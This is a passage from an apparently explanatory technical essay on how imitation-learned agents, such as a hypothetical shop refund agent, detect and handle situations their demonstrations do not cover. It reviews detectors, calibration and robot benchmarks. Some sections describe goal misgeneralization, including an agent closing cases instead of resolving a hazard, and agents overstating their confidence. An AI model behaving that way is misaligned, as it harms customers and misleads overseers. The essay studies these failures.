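To find those states, designers can let the agent act during training. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), starts by training a policy on the demonstrator's runs. The policy then acts, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each state it reaches. Designers then train a policy on the old and new data together, and repeat the cycle. In early rounds the demonstrator can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in states that a better one would avoid.

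Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A controller trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so it never showed how to get free. DAgger added the stuck positions to the training data, and the controller learned to escape.

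These results need not contradict the proofs that questioning the demonstrator doesn't help in the worst case. In the worst case that Rajaraman and colleagues construct, mistakes in unseen states compound no matter what the learner does. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's rule, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. The kart's controller, a linear function of a small image, probably could not reproduce a person's steering. DAgger is most promising when the agent can't copy the demonstrator perfectly but can recover from its mistakes.

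Its main drawback is that an unfinished policy has to act. Gao and colleagues note that real attempts take robot developers' time, equipment, energy and often human effort, and that a failure may damage objects. The refund agent could draft replies while staff send their own. This is cheap and safe, but the shop would never see what happens after the agent refuses a claim. To learn about bank disputes, the shop would have to refuse some valid claims or hire people to play customers. The agent could also ask staff during deployment, but then a customer has to wait for the answer.

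Designers can instead disturb the demonstrator, for example by having software add small random errors to a person's steering and recording the corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier work that changed how experts collect data to cover likely failures. Their own theory supports the idea, since it shows that plain imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator's runs are sufficiently spread out and the demonstrator's actions keep the system stable.

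This is safer than DAgger because the person stays in control, but small disturbances reach only nearby states. No small change turns an ordinary refund request into an email about a product recall. To cover recalls, the designers would have to think of them, write realistic emails and record how staff reply.

### What coverage means for a language model

A language model's state is all the text so far, so almost every long prompt is new to it. In *The Coverage Principle*, Block and colleagues (2025) define coverage in terms of the model instead of the data, as the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses. They argue that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for further training and methods such as best-of-N sampling to succeed.

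If each draw has a 1% chance of being a good answer, 100 draws will include at least one good answer 63% of the time, and 500 draws will 99% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, sampling is unlikely to find one in any reasonable number of draws. Reinforcement learning that starts from the model's own answers has the same problem, because there is rarely a good answer to reward.

Block and colleagues show that ordinary next-token training tends to produce good coverage. Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and avoids cross-entropy's dependence on sequence length. Since cross-entropy can be a poor guide to later performance, they propose ways to choose among saved versions of a model, and changes to training and sampling that improve coverage.

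However, this kind of coverage doesn't limit how often the model replies badly. A model that gives the heater customer a sensible reply 40% of the time has excellent coverage, even if it refuses a third of the time. Ten sampled replies will include at least one refusal 98% of the time, and a scorer that ranks replies by money kept will choose a refusal.

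## Detecting that no demonstration applies

Even a log with good coverage misses some requests, and the agent can use a fallback for them only if something detects that they differ from those in the log. Designers usually add a detector that scores each state or each attempt at a task and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Three questions a detector can address

A detector can test whether the state is unlike those in the demonstrations, whether the demonstrations leave the right action ambiguous, or whether the agent is about to fail. In the shop, any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

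Suppose a customer writes in Portuguese that her mug arrived cracked, and the log contains only English messages. The request is unlike those in the log, but under every plausible reading of the log, it should be handled as an ordinary damaged-goods complaint. An agent that reads Portuguese will probably handle it well.

Now suppose staff refunded every item returned within thirty days, all of them unopened, and refused every later return, all of them opened. A customer wants to return an unopened item on day 31. The request is only one day away from many logged ones, so it isn't unusual. But two rules fit the log, "refuse after thirty days" and "refuse opened goods", and only the first excludes this refund, so the agent has to guess which to follow, though it may guess right.

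The agent can also fail on a familiar request with a clear answer. For example, a customer might report a cracked mug in plain English, and the agent might look up the wrong order and refund a different item.

The recalled heater should set off all three alarms. Nothing in the log resembles it, the usual response to a late return conflicts with the usual response to faulty goods, and the agent may leave the customer with a dangerous appliance.

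### When the log fits more than one rule

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the task of spotting such conflicts *inductive ambiguity identification*. It illustrates the task with a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A better learner would notice that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask what the user meant.

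"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning does this by keeping every rule that fits the data so far. The agent acts when all the remaining rules give the same answer and asks a person when they don't. It would ask about the item on day 31, and the answer would eliminate one of the two rules. If the designers start with 20 rules that each give a definite answer, every query eliminates at least one, so the agent asks at most 19 times, and it never makes a mistake if one of the 20 is correct.

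That last condition is hard to meet. If none of the rules describes what staff do, the rules that remain can agree on a wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues report that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite ones. A version of KWIK that drops the condition may need exponentially many answers, even when the rules are linear.

A Bayesian learner instead keeps probabilities over a model's parameters, such as how much brightness matters. It becomes unsure about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day only if its model has a variable for brightness. Similarly, a learner whose refund model has no variable for product safety can't be unsure how much safety matters.

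### How detectors compute a score

Most refund agents and robots run on large neural networks, for which nobody can list every rule that fits the data. Their designers instead use scores that are easier to compute to judge whether any demonstration applies.

A nearest-neighbour detector stores an *embedding* (a list of numbers describing a state) for each logged state and measures how far a new state's embedding lies from the closest few. Designers can look at those neighbours to see why the detector did or didn't raise an alarm. The detector misses any difference between states that the embedding leaves out.

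Density models estimate how probable a state is under the distribution that produced the log. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn familiar observations into what looks like Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation should produce numbers too large to be such noise, so the sum of their squares serves as the score. With 1,000 numbers, that sum is normally close to 1,000. An observation that produced all zeros would be extremely odd, but it would get the lowest possible score, because Gaussian noise is densest at zero.

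Reconstruction error measures how badly a network rebuilds a state after compressing it. The network learns to rebuild familiar states well, so a high error suggests an unfamiliar one. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this signal on mobile robots. But a network that has learned to rebuild ordinary English could reproduce the heater email almost perfectly, because the words are common and only the situation is new. A long complaint full of typing errors might produce a much higher error. Random network distillation has a similar weakness. It trains one network on familiar data to match the outputs of a second network, which is random and fixed, and treats a poor match as a sign of unfamiliar input.

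Ensemble disagreement comes closer to measuring ambiguity. Designers train several networks on the same log from different starting points and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. This works if the networks learn different rules, but they may all learn the easiest one. Five networks that have each learned "refuse after thirty days" will all refuse the unopened item on day 31. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training and use. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their tests because of this extra computation and because earlier work had found random network distillation more accurate.

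A language model can also indicate its uncertainty through its token probabilities or by giving its confidence as a percentage. These percentages tend to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks predicted a 77% chance of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks tested, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and method.

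An overconfident agent's confidence estimates can still be useful. If it reports 90% when it succeeds and 70% when it fails, an alarm that triggers below 80% would work perfectly. Estimates that hardly vary with the truth are a more serious problem. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent reviewed data analyses and estimated how often a slightly different analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the real frequencies at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when the data didn't.

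### What familiar data alone cannot teach

A detector of unseen states usually has only familiar examples to learn from. Fang, Li and colleagues study when such a detector can succeed in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending their 2022 conference paper). They call detection learnable if, as the data grow, some method's error approaches the lowest achievable error at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

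Fang and colleagues prove that no method can detect undemonstrated inputs for every possible pair of demonstrated and undemonstrated distributions, and they conclude that designers shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. If the two distributions overlap, the same input could come from either, and no rule can label it correctly both times. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A finite log of demonstrations always leaves gaps between its examples, and unseen states might lie in those gaps.

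Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also consider a weaker standard, under which the learner can keep collecting data until it has enough, without knowing in advance how much it will need. A lack of overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar distributions still isn't sufficient in general. But detection becomes learnable if unseen states always lie more than some fixed distance τ from the familiar ones, or if there is no overlap and either distribution has a smooth density.

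In the fixed-distance case, their procedure amounts to nearest-neighbour detection. It treats a new state as familiar if it lies within τ of a logged one and raises an alarm otherwise. It never misses an unseen state, and its false alarms become rarer as the log covers more states. Some methods use this kind of threshold to decide when to ask for help.

### Why likeness depends on the representation

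The shop can rely on that result only if its distance measure places every request needing a new kind of reply far from the logged ones. Suppose the agent describes each request by the number of days since purchase and a hazard flag, which is 1 if the message mentions a hazard and 0 otherwise. The heater is 425 days old, and the message about it mentions a hazard. The closest logged return came after 420 days and mentioned no hazard, so the distance is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. If late returns in the log are typically five days apart, the heater request looks ordinary.

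If the designers measure time in years instead, the typical gap between late returns shrinks to 0.014, while the heater is 1.0 from its nearest neighbour, more than 70 times as far. The heater now stands out, although the request is the same. No choice of units will make it stand out if the description omits hazards.

An embedding from a neural network has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody sets their scales by hand. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors that use the features or the uncertainty of a classifier trained on familiar data. These detectors flag a state as unfamiliar when the classifier is unsure about it or when its features lie far from those of the familiar data, but neither is the same as being unfamiliar. A network trained to choose among the shop's four replies need not represent recalls,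 because no logged decision depended on one. In the study, larger models, more data and better uncertainty estimates did not fix the mismatch.

The shop could use embeddings from a general language model, whose training data includes text about recalls. The designers can test a candidate embedding by checking whether logged requests that received different replies lie further apart than those that received the same reply. This check is useful, but it covers only differences that already occur in the log.

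### Choosing a threshold

*Conformal calibration* turns any score into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. The shop sets aside 199 ordinary requests that it didn't use to build the detector and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it takes the 190th score as the threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

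When another ordinary request arrives, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of exceeding it is 10/200, or 5%.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it but catch only 5% of unseen states. The share a detector catches depends on the quality of its score, which calibration doesn't improve.

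A robot needs a guarantee for its whole run. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of successful runs would set off at least one. Xu and colleagues therefore use a ceiling that changes over time:

threshold at step t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful calibration runs at step t, and h_t is a margin also computed from successful runs. A new successful run then stays below the ceiling from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α.

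All this assumes that the new case is *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that any ordering of them would be equally likely. If the shop calibrates in spring, December's gift returns may get higher scores even if they are ordinary for the time of year. If a quarter of them exceed the threshold, their false-alarm rate is 25%, even if the threshold was set for a lower rate. People's reactions to the agent can also change its inputs. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn of the classifier, and customers could similarly learn which phrases get a refund.

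A request that differs from all the calibration cases breaks the assumption by definition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the heater. Taylor and colleagues add that being right 95% of the time isn't good enough when a single error could be very harmful.

### Tests on robots

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures in robots that had learned by imitation. They calibrated the detectors on successful runs only, because failures are too varied to collect in advance. They tested four simulated manipulation tasks, with 2,000 runs each, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 50 runs each. To create unfamiliar conditions in simulation, they moved the camera by 10 cm mid-run. In the real towel-folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In the real spill-cleaning task, they gave the robot a green towel, although it had trained only with white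 and grey ones.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failed runs that a detector flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Designers would probably do worse, because they have to choose a detector before they know which is best. Detectors based on density and random network distillation were the most accurate overall in simulation. One existing method, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished.

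Exchangeability did not hold on the real robot when thresholds set on familiar runs were applied in changed conditions. Most detectors then did worse, and some flagged nearly every run. The robot's successes in those conditions were often slow or jerky, so the detectors scored them like failures. The alarms were correct warnings of unfamiliar conditions, but many were wrong as predictions of failure. Recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped, but nobody can collect such runs for a situation they haven't foreseen.

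*SAFE* (2025) drops the assumption that a robot will fail at anything unfamiliar, because general-purpose robots meet new tasks all the time. It trains a small network to predict failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network learns from both successful and failed runs, and the tests include tasks it never saw.

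The results below are AUROC values averaged over simulated benchmarks. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
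| Density model | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE's best network on unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The token score applied to only two of the four combinations of robot model and benchmark. The nearest-neighbour and density detectors also used failed runs, scoring each state by how much closer it was to failures than to successes. They matched *SAFE* on seen tasks but lost more accuracy on unseen ones.

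The choice of distance measure also had a large effect. For one robot model on unseen tasks, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.53 with Mahalanobis distance, 0.68 with Euclidean distance and 0.71 with cosine distance. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the data vary along it, and cosine distance ignores the length of the embedding.

On a real robot, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, *SAFE* again came first. It did much worse in a later test where conditions differed more from calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added clutter, new objects and changed lighting, and measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For one robot model, SAFE's F1 was 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. The comparison is slightly unfair to SAFE, because more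 than half the runs failed and its F1 is an average over strict and lenient thresholds. But it shows that a detector can lose most of its usefulness in a new setting.

As a remedy, SAFECAST deliberately adds disturbances to the training and calibration runs, such as distracting objects and reworded instructions. This raised F1 to 0.54 for that robot model, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under kinds of disturbance they didn't include.

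Other recent work tries to make alarms more timely. *FailureSpot* (2026) judges a detector at each moment of a run instead of once per run. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts where a proposed action will lead before the robot takes it. A detector may also need several signals, because a robot can act consistently without making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore checks whether the robot's plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to check whether progress has stalled.

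### Tests on language-model agents

In language-model agents, warning signs of failure seem to appear late. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions from three benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. The agents stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on token probabilities scored 0.60 or lower, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

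Li and colleagues propose that low confidence midway through a search is a poor guide to the final answer because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts included at least one such switch. They found that letting the agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low worked better than interrupting it midway. A refund agent could likewise run its check after choosing a reply but before sending it, since nothing has happened to the customer yet. An agent that acts at every step, such as a robot, doesn't have this option.

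Pooling results from many tasks can make a detector look better than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it uses no information about what the agent does during an attempt, so it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

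A predictor of this kind scored 0.945 over whole benchmarks. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping bad runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. The 0.85 for final confidence pools many questions, so some of it may also come from recognising hard ones.

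Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate, but mostly in judging the task rather than the particular attempt. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent for stating confidence that matches the outcome. The agent learned to tell earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. *TRACER* (2026) reports an alarm that typically went off within the first 3% to 13% of a run on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compared with 25% to 60% for many other measures. An alarm that early may well reflect the difficulty of the task more than any mistake by the agent.

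Recognising difficult kinds of request would still help the shop decide which requests to take away from the agent. The limitation matters more if the shop wants to catch the agent looking up the wrong order for a cracked mug.

### Thirty alarms a day

How useful an alarm is also depends on how rare unseen states are. Of the shop's 500 daily requests, the earlier estimate of 1.2% implies that six are of an unseen type. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 494. Each day it produces

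6 × 0.95 = 5.7 correct alarms and 494 × 0.05 = 24.7 false ones

The shop gets about 30 alarms a day, and fewer than one in five is real. The detector misses about one unseen request every three days.

The proportion of real alarms falls quickly as unseen states become rarer. If they made up 0.1% of requests, the same detector would raise about 25 alarms a day, and only one in 54 would be real. Staff who had dismissed fifty false alarms in a row might not look closely at the next one.

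A higher threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more unseen requests. At a setting that flags 1% of ordinary requests and 70% of unseen ones, the shop would get about nine alarms a day, nearly half of them real, and miss almost two unseen requests. Which setting is better depends on how much trouble an alarm causes and how much harm a miss does.

Catching 95% with 5% false alarms is also optimistic compared with the results of the robot tests. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 57% of what it should. At that rate, the shop would miss between two and three unseen requests a day. Emails may be easier to sort than robot runs, but the designers would need to measure this.

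Running separate detectors for unfamiliar states, ambiguity and failure produces more false alarms. If each detector raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary requests, and rarely on the same ones, the total approaches 15%, or 74 false alarms a day.

Misses average one every three days, but they will also probably come in clusters. Emails about the same recall resemble one another, so a detector that overlooks the first will probably overlook most of the others. A recall that brings 60 emails in a week could produce 60 alarms or almost none.

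## Acting by analogy with the nearest demonstrations

After an alarm flags the heater request, the agent still has to respond to it. The simplest fallback is to find the most similar logged cases and do what staff did in them.

### The case for extrapolating

Every useful agent extrapolates to some extent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in the real world will probably never see the same state twice. If the refund agent acted only on emails identical to logged ones, staff would have to answer nearly all of the 500 daily requests. The customer who reported a cracked mug in Portuguese would have to wait for a person, even though the log makes the right reply clear.

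Acting by analogy is justified if an action that is right in one state is nearly as good in similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*, and use it to prove a guarantee for agents that can ask for help. In simplified notation, it says

|V(s, a) − V(s, a′)| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

where a is what the demonstrator would do in the new state s, and a′ is what the demonstrator did in a similar state s′. V is the value of taking an action in s, and L limits how quickly a borrowed decision loses value with distance. Suppose returns differ only in age and L is 10 cents a day. Copying a decision about a 420-day-old purchase for one that is 425 days old then costs at most 50 cents.

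The heater violates this assumption if distance depends only on age. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case with X-rays. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the state would place the two far apart. Describing states this way keeps the assumption true, but designers then need to know in advance where the right action changes, which they often hope to learn from the demonstrations.

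### Heaven or Hell

Without an assumption of this kind or outside help, no rule for choosing actions is safe. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions, with no evidence about which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. If it always picks the first action, it fails in every world where that action leads to Hell, and if it tosses a coin, it fails half the time. It can't learn from experience because its first choice is permanent.

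Doing nothing doesn't solve the problem either, because it also has consequences. If the shop doesn't answer the heater email, the customer may keep using the heater.

Theorists avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, by giving it prior knowledge such as a safe policy, or by letting it ask for help. Some compare an agent's performance only with the best possible from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell would get a perfect score by this measure, because every action there is equally bad.

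Demonstrations are a kind of prior knowledge, but they cover only some states. They help in a new state only if decisions made in other states are evidence of what to do there, and the log isn't enough to confirm that they are. The shop can reasonably risk acting by analogy when a mistake costs $40, but not when it might cause a fire.

### What networks do far from their data

A neural network doesn't usually search for the nearest demonstration, so its behaviour in an unseen state depends on what training left behind. Many researchers expected networks to behave erratically there. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant instead. They call it the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network couldn't see its input:

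f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ loss(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data. For a network trained to predict which reply staff chose, f* is the overall frequency of each reply. If staff refused a third of all requests, the network's predicted probability of refusal would drift towards one third on a very unfamiliar request, even if nobody would refuse that request.

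Kang and colleagues found this pattern in eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and two types of network. The more easily a separate model could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the constant. They suggest that each layer of a trained network responds mainly to the few kinds of variation that mattered in training. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, which are fixed numbers added to every input's signal, and these produce roughly the best constant answer.

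Designers can therefore try to make the constant answer a cautious one. In one test, an agent either assigned an image to one of ten classes or abstained. It earned +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network predicted the reward for each option, and the agent took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of

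0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining earns 0, so it is the best single choice to make for every image. As the researchers added noise to the images, the reward-predicting agent abstained more often, although it had not been trained on noisy images. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting agent's lead grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues add that other methods of abstaining probably work better.

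The shop could use this design by making "pass to staff" the option worth 0, but it would have to make the penalty for a wrong reply large enough. Suppose a full refund is the right reply to 85% of all requests. With a penalty of 4, always refunding earns an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25, which is better than 0, so the agent would tend to refund. A penalty of 6 lowers that average to −0.05 and makes passing the request to staff the default again.

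The drift also has exceptions. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. Another network's estimates of people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. The network gave the speckled faces higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

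Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a common type of simple network becomes linear far from the data. If such a network predicted a refund's cost from the age of the purchase, its prediction could keep rising indefinitely as the purchase gets older. The reference policies for the simulated robots in Rudner and colleagues' study also behaved differently, becoming more certain away from the demonstrations.

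The heater email could well be another exception, since most of it reads like an ordinary late return. A cautious default protects better against garbled or completely unfamiliar input than against a request that looks familiar but differs in one crucial way.

### Defaults in language models and robots

A fine-tuned language model has a different default because it already knows a great deal before fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, to answer questions. Some of the fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar, meaning they required knowledge the model lacked. When the model was then tested on unfamiliar questions, it drifted towards the answers given in those examples. When half of them had the answer B and half had C, the model moved towards an even split between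 B and C.

Labelling the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, the model's answers no longer depended on familiarity.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The model earned +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so guessing among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the score for abstaining was −3 and abstained when it was 0.

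The shop could therefore find logged requests that the base model handles badly and label them "pass to staff". But the email about the heater might not trigger this default, because it may resemble text about product recalls in the model's training data, and the model may then answer from general knowledge.

Some robots replay the nearest demonstration. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They used a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. When they put the cup between two demonstrated positions, the robot reproduced one of the recorded sequences almost exactly instead of blending the two. It did the same when they replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, usually falling back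 on one or two default sequences.

They then built a lookup table that finds the most similar recorded image and plays the movements that went with it. It succeeded as often as the diffusion policy in familiar conditions and chose its movements in less than 1% of the time the diffusion policy took. It can also stop when the best match is too poor. With a strict threshold, one version flagged all seven altered scenes they tried. With a looser one, it flagged two and found the right demonstration for the other five. These results come from a small dataset, and He and colleagues expect that policies trained on much more data may generalise more.

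### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also act capably in a new environment but earn little reward because it appears to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralization* in their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

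In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never shown whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers couldn't have told from the training score which one the agent had learned to follow.

Imitation can itself become the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was supposed to navigate to rewarding places but instead learned to imitate a demonstration. Similarly, a refund agent trained to resolve complaints might learn to get cases closed, because the two went together in the log. It could refund the heater within seconds, write a courteous reply and close the case while the customer goes on using the heater.

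Greater skill doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a learned reward. If the learned reward is wrong, a better model can make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. A cautious default may not help either. A CoinRun level with the coin in a new place looks much like any other level, so little would push the network's output towards a constant.

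More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective as well. If only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of the average reward, so ordinary training only weakly penalises this behaviour. But the agent's *regret*, the gap between its reward and the best possible, is still large in those rare levels. Training that minimises the largest expected regret therefore concentrates on them.

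The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises average reward but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In simulated grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, but they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. Both remedies require training situations in which the goals lead to different actions, such as invented recall emails for the shop's agent.

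### How far current policies generalise

Recent tests on robots show that high scores on familiar tasks can hide very poor generalisation. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks on which many vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, success fell to 0%. The models still made grasping movements when the target object was replaced with an irrelevant one, and meaningless instructions didn't change what they did. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that almost all the models it tested ignored the instructions.

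Newer models do better, but how much better depends on what changes. *APT* (2026) reports a model that completed 96.1% of the original LIBERO tasks. On the altered tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*, it scored 93.6% with new lighting, 92.3% with new backgrounds, 80.1% with a new arrangement of objects and 63.1% when the robot started in a different position. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also found that new camera angles and starting positions generally cause more trouble than new lighting or backgrounds. A change of position matters more because it requires different movements.

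Entirely new tasks remain much harder. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), four models trained on a large collection of simulated household tasks succeeded at only 0.7% to 4.4% of attempts at multi-step tasks they hadn't seen. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies on real robots in homes, offices, factories and other places, without training them for the specific tasks. In 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, general-purpose AI agents built on leading language models did about as well as specialised robot policies, even though the language models weren't built to control robots. None of the systems completed open-ended tasks reliably.

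Reinforcement learning seems to generalise better than imitation, though some of its apparent advantage is better performance overall. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained the same robot model both ways on a simulated pick-and-place task. The model trained with reinforcement learning performed much better with new positions and with objects that moved during the attempt, and somewhat better with new objects and instructions. It had no clear advantage when only the appearance of the scene changed.

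*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives approximate success rates from that study and reports similar results when it repeated the training:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 75% |

Reinforcement learning led by 16 percentage points in familiar conditions and 20 in unfamiliar ones, so most of its lead existed before the conditions changed. It also learned by trial and error in a simulator, which an agent with only a log can't do.

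All these results depend on what counts as unfamiliar. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) argues that calling a task "unseen" is vague, because the task may closely resemble something in the training data. Its method retrieves the nearest training demonstrations and has a vision-language model judge how the test task differs from them. The shop could likewise compare its test emails with the nearest demonstrations before concluding that the agent handles new cases well.

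### Revising the policy after deployment

An agent that extrapolates badly may still do well if it learns from the outcome. Ni and colleagues propose treating the policy learned from the log as a starting belief for the agent to revise. To do this, the agent has to remember what has happened since deployment, sometimes try actions it is uncertain about, and switch to others when those fail.

In the Bayesian version of this idea, the agent considers many models M of its environment, all consistent with the log D. After a history h of new experience, it updates their probabilities:

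Pr(M | D, h) ∝ Pr(M | D) · Pr(h | M, D)

Suppose the shop starts selling $40 lamps, and the agent doesn't know whether customers with damaged lamps will accept replacements. A refund costs $40. A replacement costs $25 if the customer accepts it and $65 if she insists on a refund afterwards. The agent gives equal probability to a model in which 90% of customers accept and one in which 30% do. A replacement then costs $41 on average, so an agent that can't learn always gives refunds.

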